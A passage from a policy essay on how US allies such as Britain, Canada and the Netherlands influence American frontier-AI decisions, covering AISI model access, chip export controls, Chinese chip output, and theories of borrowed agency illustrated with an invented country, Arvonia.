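Britain has no right to the access it recovered. A developer can decline to hand over a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, and the White House can repeat its request at any time without publishing a rule or consulting Congress. RUSI contrasts the classified American threshold with the EU's AI Act, which gives the European AI Office published powers to request information and evaluate general-purpose models. RUSI says developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. AISI may get more from them because it can't punish them for what it finds, but that lack of power also leaves it without recourse when they refuse.

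The two governments were also diverging on regulation as Britain regained access. Narayan planned to argue in his speech that frontier developers could not be left to regulate themselves, and Burnham had told the United Nations that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue common safety standards. Trump preferred that the companies largely police themselves. If the Telegraph is right, Britain's testers regained access without Britain publicly dropping its position. Butcher expects the disagreement to grow now that AISI has access again. AISI would then have to keep asking for new models while British ministers campaign for rules that the White House opposes.

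## Whether changes in American policy reach frontier AI itself

British testers who get access to a model before release can help fix its safeguards, as they did for Anthropic in 2025. Most of what allies have sought from Washington affects models less directly. Chip export rules affect where computing power is located, and equipment controls affect how many chips China can make. Either could change which frontier models exist, who builds them, when, or how safely, but only through several steps. The evidence for some of those steps is much stronger than for others.

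### Where American developers keep their computing power

No public source gives the share of American frontier developers' computing power that is located abroad. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) comes closest, estimating the total computing power five developers used at the end of 2025. It measures computing power in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same theoretical processing power. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million.

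Data on individual sites suggest that most of this computing is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts about 500,000 H100 equivalents, over 40% of Anthropic's total, on a single Amazon campus in Indiana. SpaceXAI had nearly 90% of its computing at two sites in Memphis. The five largest AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks are all in the United States. The biggest, Colossus 2, draws 1,246 megawatts.

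National totals are consistent with this. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. But these totals don't settle the question because, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes, a machine's location doesn't show who uses it. Companies can rent chips abroad, as OpenAI could in Norway or a Norwegian company could in Texas.

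Allied countries have little of this capacity. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, found that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appeared to hold less computing power than the Indiana campus. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major AI cluster publicly known to be operating.

### Whether looser export rules have moved any of it abroad

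There is no sign yet that changes in American policy have affected frontier AI itself. BIS never enforced the country caps, so dropping them removed only a future limit. Estimates of the American share were around 75% in 2025 and 72% in late 2026, but they used different methods, so the small difference doesn't show that the share fell.

The Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi is the best candidate for a case where a change in American policy affected frontier AI. OpenAI will use the campus, and G42 will probably own the chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* listed no operating capacity there in November 2026. It expected the first 200 megawatts in December, with about 253,000 H100 equivalents, although its latest satellite image was a year old. That much computing power would be about five times what the old cap on chip exports would ordinarily have allowed the whole country over three years.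 But an American company such as Oracle could have sought approval to build there outside the cap, so the repeal may have affected who owns the chips more than whether the site exists.

Epoch AI projects that the campus will reach one gigawatt and about 2 million H100 equivalents in early 2028, which is more than OpenAI used worldwide at the end of 2025. But OpenAI forecasts that it will have "low double-digit" gigawatts by 2027, so even at one gigawatt the campus would be at most about a tenth of OpenAI's capacity.

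Chip export rules were probably not what held back data centre construction in most allied countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries and found that it depends most on how long the site takes to get power and start operating. A one-year delay would cost an American site about $543 million, while doubling its electricity price would cost $441 million. They estimate that a project takes about 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States and 22 months in the UAE, not counting any delays there from the war in Iran. Germany was the slowest of the ten, even though the diffusion rule had put it in the favoured group. More than a year after they were announced, none of the European Commission's "gigafactories" was under construction.

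Allied sites could affect when AI models appear if American sites took much longer to come online. In the same model, a one-year delay drops the United States to fifth place, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. A developer could then train sooner by going abroad, provided that Washington let the chips leave. But while a memory shortage limits chip production, most chips installed in Finland would otherwise have gone to places like Texas. Going abroad saves the developer time only on chips that would otherwise have waited for electricity.

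Phillips-Robins and his co-authors argue that the countries hosting this construction will shape who controls AI and what values it has. That claim seems too strong for a country that only provides the site. Finland could tax a data centre, inspect it or close it, but this would not let it decide what OpenAI trains there. OpenAI could also train its next model somewhere else.

### How many AI chips China can make

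The effect of equipment controls on Chinese chip production is much better documented. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026. Nvidia will make 5.9 million, and each does far more work. In H100 equivalents, the comparison is:

880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8%

In Senate testimony, Feith (2026) cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. By that estimate, Huawei's output is 1–2% of the total for all American designers, not just Nvidia.

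Part of the gap comes from lithography. Without EUV machines, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the process TSMC uses to make Nvidia's newest generation of chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than 5-nanometre-class chips before the end of the decade.

For now, though, a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei more. American rules announced in December 2024 restricted sales of this memory to China, and two of the three main suppliers are South Korean. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 will use a slower kind, and the remaining 510,000 depend on smuggled memory or an old stockpile.

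Epoch AI also compares Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make from Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone. It multiplies Nvidia's advantage in usable memory by its advantage in computing power per gigabyte:

- 2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200 times Huawei's output
- 2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100 times Huawei's output

In these forecasts, the memory gap shrinks quickly as Chinese factories expand, while the gap in chip performance grows. If they are right, the Dutch refusal to sell EUV machines will matter more in 2028 than it does now. That refusal is also the clearest case of an ally's decision affecting who can build frontier AI, although Washington lobbied the Dutch rather than the reverse.

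Chinese developers also use chips from outside China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing power. The plausible range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because the evidence includes journalists' interviews, sale contracts and photographs of chips.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reports that nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much more compute Chinese developers rent abroad. The November 2026 rule was meant to make it harder for them to train advanced models this way. It is too early to see an effect, because companies with pending or ongoing sales have 90 days to get the new licences (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

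### How far Chinese models trail

Estimates of the lag range from about two to ten months. American government testers at CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI finds that the best models with downloadable weights, most of which are Chinese, have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Using another index, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows the gap shrinking from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months.

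The choice of test explains much of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on those with public questions, but by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare for public questions, even unintentionally, so private tests are probably a better guide to how models perform on unfamiliar work. The gap may also be wider in some dangerous skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, performed significantly below the latest frontier models.

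### How much of the lag comes from the controls

Researchers agree that export controls limit Chinese computing power, but none of the estimates cited here separates the controls' effect on models from other causes. Epoch AI attributes much of Huawei's disadvantage to the controls, but that finding is about chips rather than models. Chatham House accepts that the controls restrict computing power but points out that DeepSeek still built highly competitive models by managing memory better and using synthetic data.

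The most direct evidence that chip shortages delay models comes from DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model on Huawei chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. The difficulty was partly due to software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers in China will prefer Western chips for at least a few more years.

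A rough calculation shows why computing power can't be the whole explanation. Suppose that a model's ability depended on nothing else and that Chinese developers had a seventh as much of it as American ones, which is about the ratio of the national totals. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the time needed to close a sevenfold gap is:

ln 7 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 1.4 years, or about 17 months

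Most measured lags are half that or less. This may be because Chinese developers get more out of each chip, learn from American models that are already public, or rent more foreign computing than anyone has counted. The calculation is crude, since national totals include many chips that no frontier developer uses, but it gives a reason to doubt that doubling the chip gap would double the lag.

American policy may also have its main effect on how widely a country can use AI, rather than on how good its models are. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but argued that America's larger stock of chips would still matter for the economy and for technological leadership. CAISI's result the following spring suggests the prediction was too early. The distinction between model quality and computing capacity is still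 useful, because a country with few chips might train one excellent model and then be unable to run it for hundreds of millions of users.

The evidence is weakest on whether a Chinese lag changes what American developers do. A close rival might push OpenAI or Anthropic to release models sooner and test them less, but nobody has measured this effect well. The lag has a more predictable effect on security. Anyone can download the leading Chinese models, and nobody can recall them afterward. If such a model arrives eight months after an American one with the same hacking ability, defenders with access to the American model have had that long to use it to find and fix security flaws.

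### What an exemption or a delay is worth

Putting some of these quantities on one scale makes the allies' gains easier to judge. Several are forecasts, and all are approximate.

| Quantity | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| One country's ordinary cap under the diffusion rule, over three years | 50,000 |
| First stage of the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi | 253,000 |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 |
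| Chips China could make from memory stockpiled before the December 2024 rule | 1 million |
| Three million Nvidia H200s | 3 million |
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 23 million |

Delaying a restriction can give Chinese firms time to build a large stockpile. They bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in the last few months of 2024, before new restrictions took effect. Huawei's main chip of 2025 needs eight such stacks. If 80% of the chips survive packaging, as Epoch AI assumes, the stockpile was enough for about 1.3 million chips, nearly as many as Huawei will make in 2026. There is no evidence that allied lobbying caused that delay. But if an ally wins its exporters a few extra months before a rule takes effect, Chinese buyers who know the rule is coming could stockpile in the same way.

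The figure of three million H200s comes from *China's AI Chip Deficit*, in which the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) warned about a decision that was Washington's alone. CFR calculated that selling China that many in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Actual sales seem to have been far smaller. FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) reports that the head of BIS told Congress in July that Chinese firms had bought some H200s, but that there had been "very few shipments".

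The Dutch exemptions are harder to value because no public estimate converts immersion lithography machines into AI chips. They might have an effect through memory, since memory factories also use these machines. If the MATCH Act's stricter rules would halve the high-bandwidth memory that China makes in 2028, Huawei could make about half a million fewer H100 equivalents from domestic memory that year. Keeping the exemptions would then preserve half of Huawei's expected output from that source, but it would hardly change the overall gap because that amount is only about 0.5% of Nvidia's output.

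The end of the diffusion rule may have let advanced chips reach China, which no ally had requested. A July 2026 letter to the head of BIS, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), argues that rescinding the rule left a loophole in a related one, which requires chip factories to check their customers. It cites reporting that an unknown number of advanced chips may be reaching China as a result. If so, removing a rule that Poland and Portugal disliked may have helped Chinese developers more than Polish or Portuguese ones. But BIS could have closed the loophole without restoring the country caps that the allies wanted removed.

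### What access rules change

For 18 days, the June order against Anthropic changed who could use two finished models. Anthropic added a classifier to get the order lifted, so American pressure slightly changed its safeguards. There is no evidence that the order, or the allies' objections to it, changed what the company trained next.

Lost sales could in principle affect later models, because revenue pays for computing power. Anthropic's annualised revenue was reportedly approaching $45 billion in May, and its spending on computing was due to double in one quarter, to about $6 billion. Losing British customers for two weeks would make very little difference to a company growing that fast. The order's effect on trust could matter more than the outage if it led customers in many countries to stay away for years.

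That effect is still unclear. Daniel Remler, a former State Department adviser, told a panel soon after the order that the industry was "frozen in place" while it waited for a more coherent policy, according to Axios. The UAE's Omran Sharaf thought it was too early to tell what such decisions would mean for the spread of American technology. If foreign customers do turn to Chinese models, Chinese firms' revenue would grow from a low base. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do combined.

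Giving testers access to the models can affect the models more directly than giving customers access. AISI's part in redesigning Anthropic's safeguards is the best-documented effect any ally has had on how safely a frontier developer works. But AISI had that access before Britain lobbied Washington for it in the autumn, so the lobbying could at most restore it.

### Whether small changes add up

A defender of the Washington route could object that a single year's figures miss effects that build up over time. One EUV machine would have made little difference to the world's chip supply in 2019. By 2026, the lack of such machines had helped leave Huawei's best chip with about a seventh of the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's, and Epoch AI expects the gap to exceed 17-fold in 2027. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe a similar process among developers, in which more computing power leads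 to better models, which bring in customers and the money to buy more computing power.

The objection is convincing for machines and skills, which last, but much less so for a fixed quantity of chips or parts. An immersion machine bought during a few months' delay can print chips for many years if somebody maintains it. China's memory stockpile, by contrast, will probably run out in 2026. The first stage of the Abu Dhabi campus would have equaled about 15% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025, but will equal less than 4% a year later if the company's total quadruples again.

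Allies could also build leverage over access. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* argues that foreign governments and companies will hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's AI computing power. The EU had less than 5% in 2025. To raise that share much, it would have to build faster than the United States for several years. Faster permits and grid connections would help it more than another exemption from Washington.

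## Whether borrowed influence counts as agency

A state has borrowed influence when it achieves something by getting a stronger ally to act. If Washington relaxes a rule because Canada asked, Canada has made a difference, but American officials made the decision and can reverse it. Whether Canada has exercised agency depends on how agency is defined. Some writers think a state has agency if it brings about what it wants by any means. Others think the state must also be able to manage when the stronger state refuses.

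### Dahl's test of power

*The Concept of Power* (1957), by the political scientist Robert Dahl, proposes a definition that suits the less demanding view: one actor has power over another to the extent that it can get the other to do something it would not otherwise do.

"The Concept of Power", Robert Dahl's 1957 paper, describes a man who stands on a street corner and commands every driver to keep to the right. They all do, but they would have done so anyway, so he has no power over them. A policeman does have power if he makes cars turn at a junction where most would have gone straight. Allied lobbying can resemble either case, depending on whether Washington would have done what the ally wanted anyway.

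Dahl also gives the idea a number. Let p₁ be the probability that the second actor responds in a certain way if the first one acts, and p₂ the probability of the same response if the first does nothing. The amount of power is the difference:

M = p₁ − p₂

In Dahl's example, a student left to himself has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99%, so Dahl's power over his reading is 0.98. Power measured this way can also be negative, as when a father asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn, and the boy goes swimming because he was asked. An ally's lobbying against a rule could likewise make a president more determined to keep it.

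The formula does not require the first actor to carry out the action itself. Dahl describes a company whose president announces every new policy and whose top officials comply immediately, but the head of sales had proposed each policy to the president beforehand. The head of sales therefore has a good claim to be running the company.

p₂ is hard to establish because, once an ally has lobbied, nobody can observe what Washington would have done otherwise. Dahl concedes that his formal definition may call for observations that are often impossible. An ally's success may therefore be luck. In *Power and Luck*, Lukes and Haglund discuss the proposal that luck needs its own concept because it lets some people get what they want without trying. An ally that lobbies hard can also be lucky, if it objects to a rule that Washington was going to drop anyway.

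### Derivative power and proxy agency

Long (2017), in *Small States, Great Power?*, applies Dahl's framework to small states. By "small" he means the weaker party in an unequal relationship, so even Japan is small in its dealings with Washington. Such a state can use an asset of its own, as Panama can use its canal, or act together with others. It can also persuade a larger state to act in the smaller state's interests, which Long calls derivative power. In Washington, for example, its leaders can appeal to American missionary zeal or court a particular part of the bureaucracy.

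Long draws on Michael Handel's 1981 book on weak states, which distinguishes the strength a state has at home from the strength it can get from others, mainly through alliances. Long also follows Handel in judging a small state's strength against its own interests and needs. By that measure, a country that wants one exemption doesn't need the power to write the whole policy.

Scholars of small states disagree about whether gaining influence through an alliance means giving up autonomy. Long cites Rickli's argument that small states have to choose between the two in European security, but replies that they may seek influence to restrain others and increase their own autonomy. For instance, an ally that persuaded Washington to leave licensing decisions to national governments would gain both.

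David Vital concluded in 1967 that small states could rarely be truly independent. Robert Keohane objected that Vital counted hardly any foreign policy as independent except that of an unaligned state acting alone. Few states would meet that standard, and few might meet a strict definition of agency. Long's own example of a dependent state with agency is Cold War Cuba, whose foreign policy drew on Soviet support but, in his view, essentially reflected Cuban goals.

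*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran 2026) extends the argument to AI. The United States and China can't reliably verify each other's AI capabilities or commitments, so a technically able country that both of them deal with can gain influence by certifying systems or translating between their rules. It can also delay its own commitments until it sees which side's standards win. Tran's cases are South Korea, Singapore and India. The strategy works best for a state that both powers hope to win over, so it is harder for a treaty ally that Washington already counts on.

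Borrowed influence resembles what the psychologist Albert Bandura called proxy agency, in which people get what they want by influencing somebody better placed to obtain it, who then acts "on their behalf". He distinguished this from individual agency, which people exercise over what they control themselves, and collective agency, which they exercise by pooling their resources and acting together. In *Toward a Psychology of Human Agency*, he explains that earlier research had looked almost exclusively at individuals acting for themselves, although people often have no direct control over the institutions that affect their lives. Bandura also recognised that relying on a proxy makes one's security depend on somebody else's competence, power and favour.

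The phrase "on their behalf" doesn't describe allied lobbying well. A lawyer owes loyalty to the client, and voters can remove a legislator who ignores them, but American officials owe the Netherlands no loyalty and Dutch voters can't remove them. A Dutch minister therefore has to present his request as something that also serves the United States, and may have to change the request so that it does.

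Still, nearly everyone in politics works through other people. Dahl's leading example is a president who wants higher taxes and needs the Senate to approve them. In his made-up figures, a televised appeal raises the chance of approval from 0.1 to 0.4.

Frontier developers depend on others too. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent a cluster from a rival, xAI, according to Leicht's *The Moonshot* (2026), and in June it switched off two models on Washington's orders. Anthropic still seems to have agency, since it decides so much about frontier AI. But it has several suppliers of computing power and, as an American company, could have challenged the order in court. A foreign government whose hospitals had lost access to the same models had fewer options. A better question is therefore what an actor can do when the party it depends on refuses.

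### Getting one's way by permission

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives the main argument that influence by permission is not enough for agency. He defends an old republican idea of freedom, in which a person is free only if nobody dominates them. The usual illustration is a slave with a kind master. The slave may do as he likes for years, but he isn't free, because the master could stop him at any moment and answer to nobody for it.

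Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, argues for a world in which whole peoples are free from domination by other states, international agencies and multinational corporations. An ally whose exemption Washington can withdraw at will falls short of that ideal, even if Washington never withdraws it.

Pettit has argued elsewhere that nobody becomes free by ingratiating themselves with the powerful, because the powerful grant favours only while their goodwill lasts. This challenges the advice Keohane drew from the Cold War. On Pettit's view, a loyal ally might get everything it asked for and still be unfree because it had to keep asking.

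Pettit's remedy requires the weaker party to have some control over how the stronger one interferes, but not necessarily to be self-sufficient. A binding treaty might provide that control by allowing Washington to cut off access only for stated reasons, after a notice period, and subject to appeal before a panel it did not control. The nonbinding technology agreements of 2025 gave allies no such protections. Even a treaty would limit only Washington's domination. Pettit's ideal covers corporations as well as states, and Anthropic could still decline to give British testers a model, as it did in September 2026.

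One problem with this account is that it can apply too widely. Canada depended on the United States for trade and defence long before frontier AI existed. If any unchecked American power makes Canada unfree, then nearly every ally is unfree on nearly every subject, whether its lobbying succeeds or fails. Pettit's idea is more useful if domination is treated as a matter of degree. An ally is less dominated if cutting it off would seriously harm American interests, or if it could replace what it lost within weeks.

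### What Carney and Brookings want to preserve

Mark Carney made a practical version of this argument on June 14, 2026, two days after the order against Anthropic, while he was in Ireland on his way to the G7 summit. *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (Gillies and Ma, 2026) reports that he blamed the loss of access on "overreliance on certain models" and added, "It is never a good idea to have one option." He connected this with Canada's trade. More than 70% of the country's exports go to the United States, and he wants to double its exports to other countries within a decade.

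Carney also said that nobody had done anything wrong, and that the mistake would be to accept the situation and fail to diversify. Like Pettit, he worried more about Canada's exposure than about American conduct. But he asked for much less than Pettit does. A second supplier would reduce American power over Canada, but it would not limit how Washington uses the power that remains.

The exposure remained after the order ended. In early July, Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) argued that even temporary controls had made customers realise it might be unwise to rely on American models for anything essential.

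That September, Brookings responded to the same concern with a programme to give middle powers enough capacity, portability, choice and bargaining power to prevent "dependence becoming subordination". Portability means that a hospital or ministry can move its data and software to another supplier without rebuilding everything. Brookings warns that a country without these protections could keep its formal sovereignty but lose practical control of the systems it depends on.

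Its proposal, modular sovereignty, would have middle powers share large training runs, computing clusters and other things that are too expensive for each of them alone, while each country kept control of its own applications. Governments would support this mainly as customers. Public authorities in the EU spend roughly €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works, while the EU and its members have offered at most €10 billion for AI gigafactories.

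Brookings would start with Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI models for robots and industry, with investment from 44 companies and organisations. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, and Brookings acknowledges that this will leave it exposed to American export law. Japan would control the models and the factory data but would still need American permission for the hardware.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* treats dependence as less of a problem. It lists four ways to gain more control over AI: aligning with a superpower, specialising, sharing sovereignty with other countries and hedging between suppliers. Chatham House thinks middle powers can secure lasting influence if they choose deliberately where to depend on others. Pettit would answer that a person who chooses his master is still under that master's power. But choosing deliberately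 does help in practice, because a government that plans its dependence can also prepare for interruptions.

### Leicht's objection to sovereignty

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht thinks the pursuit of AI sovereignty, which he calls a "pernicious impulse", would leave middle powers with less influence. Once a government protects its own AI developer, he argues, the firms that have to use the weaker product fall behind and need protection too. Taiwan and South Korea once sheltered their industries and later returned to world markets, but they were growing faster than the countries they had to catch up with. Many of today's middle powers have ageing populations and slower growth. Leicht expects them to end up with a second-best AI industry and little that the AI powers want to buy.

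He acknowledges that his preferred alternative, negotiated access, would require countries to accept "deeply entrenched technological dependence" and some geopolitical submission. He thinks they could make it harder for Washington to break its promises by hosting data centres that American developers need, since cutting off the host would mean giving up computing power already paid for.

The June order made him doubt how far such incentives reach. Leicht wrote a few days later that allies had lost access as "mere collateral damage" of a domestic dispute, and that no economic incentive truly binds an administration like this one. He concluded that no ally can truly rely on American frontier AI. He still preferred access deals, but he worked out what real independence would cost and arrived at about $500 billion over four years. The largest items are:

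- $275–300 billion for about three million advanced chips and the data centres to house them
- $80 billion to keep voters, local communities and existing industries on side
- $65 billion for staff, including researchers hired away from American developers

He calls anything smaller "sovereignty theatre" and doesn't expect governments to pay the full price. He sees little use in a coalition that builds a weaker model instead, because it couldn't replace the best models if Washington withheld them, and countries would be better off importing those models if it didn't.

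guywj's *The Future's Not Set*, a short Substack response, calls Leicht's essay the best on the subject but warns that it could become a case for doing nothing. Leicht's choice between two worlds also leaves out the one allies experienced in June, when normally open access closed without warning for 18 days. A hospital that loses access needs an adequate substitute it can switch on the same afternoon, and a model several months behind the frontier might well do. Leicht accepts a weaker fallback for some purposes, so the disagreement is partly about what to call it and how much to spend on it.

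Leicht's critique applies best to governments that force their firms to buy a national product. Brookings would let countries use American or Chinese models wherever they can adapt them securely and cheaply. But it also wants binding public purchases from coalition suppliers, and Leicht's warning about inferior products has some force there. Brookings tries to limit the damage by confining these purchases to areas like power grids and health systems, where control and reliability matter more than price.

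Governments can also exercise agency without Washington or a national model by regulating how hospitals, banks and public bodies use AI. According to Schwab and colleagues, Leicht thinks this is where they can achieve most. The survey found that only 22% of the provisions it mapped are in binding law, so most of these governments have not used much of this power.

### Three tests

These arguments suggest three questions to ask about any case of borrowed influence:

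1. **Did the ally change the outcome?** This is Dahl's test. A yes requires that the ally acted before the decision, had some connection with the people who took it, and made the result more likely.
2. **Did the ally choose the aim itself?** Dahl's measure doesn't depend on intent, so it would credit an ally with a result it never wanted. Long and Bandura both tie influence to what the weaker party wants. But Long also observes that great powers can shape a small state's interests without any visible act of control. Evidence from before the negotiations is therefore the most useful, such as a parliamentary vote.
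3. **Could the ally have acted otherwise if refused?** This test comes from Pettit, Carney and Brookings. The answer depends on what the ally would have lost and how quickly it could have replaced it.

A single deal can do well on one test and badly on another. In June 2025, Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* credited the UAE with getting Washington to change its chip rules and called this the only semi-public feat of serious AI geopolitics by a middle power so far. Leicht later told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that the UAE had been in no position to ask for much. Both assessments can be right, because a country may change a decision and still have to accept whatever terms the other side offers.

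### An exemption that the patron can revoke

An invented case illustrates the differences. Arvonia is a small country whose hospitals use AI models from its patron, a much stronger ally. The patron bans foreign hospitals from using its best models. Arvonia lobbies for an exemption and gets one, but the patron can end it with 30 days' notice. The hospitals have no other model that can do the work. Suppose lobbying raised the chance of an exemption from 20% to 60%.

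Arvonia passes the first test, with M = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Nobody can be certain that the lobbying mattered here, but 100 such cases would produce 60 exemptions with lobbying and 20 without it. If lobbying never causes the patron to refuse an exemption it would otherwise have granted, the chance that lobbying made the difference in this case is 40 ÷ 60, or two-thirds.

Arvonia also passes the second test if, for example, its parliament voted a year earlier to keep hospitals supplied with the best models. The answer would be less clear if Arvonia had originally wanted a say in how the patron tests its models, but settled for an exemption after the patron's officials told it what to ask for.

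Arvonia fails the third test. The hospitals would have gone without if the patron had refused, and they will go without if it changes its mind. Dahl and Long would credit Arvonia with power, and Bandura's definition roughly fits as well. Pettit would call Arvonia unfree. These verdicts are compatible because the first two tests concern what Arvonia did and the third concerns its position. It seems reasonable to call the exemption an exercise of agency, as long as nobody takes it as evidence of independence.

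The right to revoke also matters on Dahl's own terms if the outcome is defined over a longer period. Suppose the patron has a one-in-five chance of ending any exemption in a given year. An exemption then has a 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% chance of lasting four years. For the outcome "hospitals still have access after four years", the calculation becomes:

M = (0.6 × 0.41) − (0.2 × 0.41) ≈ 0.16

Arvonia's power over the long-term outcome is less than half its power over the original decision. Small changes to the story also change the verdicts:

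| Version of the case | Changed the outcome? | Chose the aim? | Could act otherwise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arvonia wins an exemption it wanted and has no fallback | Probably | Yes | No |
| The patron was about to exempt every ally anyway | No | Yes | No |
| The patron's officials wrote the request for Arvonia to submit | Perhaps | Doubtful | No |
| The patron refuses, but Arvonia has a usable fallback | No | Yes | Largely |

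In the last version, Arvonia has no influence over its patron, yet its hospitals keep working. A fallback would also help Arvonia bargain. If the exemption is worth 100 a year to Arvonia and it has no alternative, the patron can demand concessions worth almost 100, but only about 40 if Arvonia has an older model that provides 60.

But building a fallback may offend the patron, which is the conflict between autonomy and influence that Rickli described. Suppose it cuts the chance of an exemption from 60% to 50%. Leaving concessions aside, Arvonia can expect:

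- Without a fallback: 0.6 × 100 = 60
- With a fallback worth 60: (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × 60) = 80
- With a fallback worth 10: (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × 10) = 55

The good fallback is worth having if it costs less than 20 a year. The poor one leaves Arvonia worse off even if it costs nothing, which is close to Leicht's worry about half-funded sovereignty projects.
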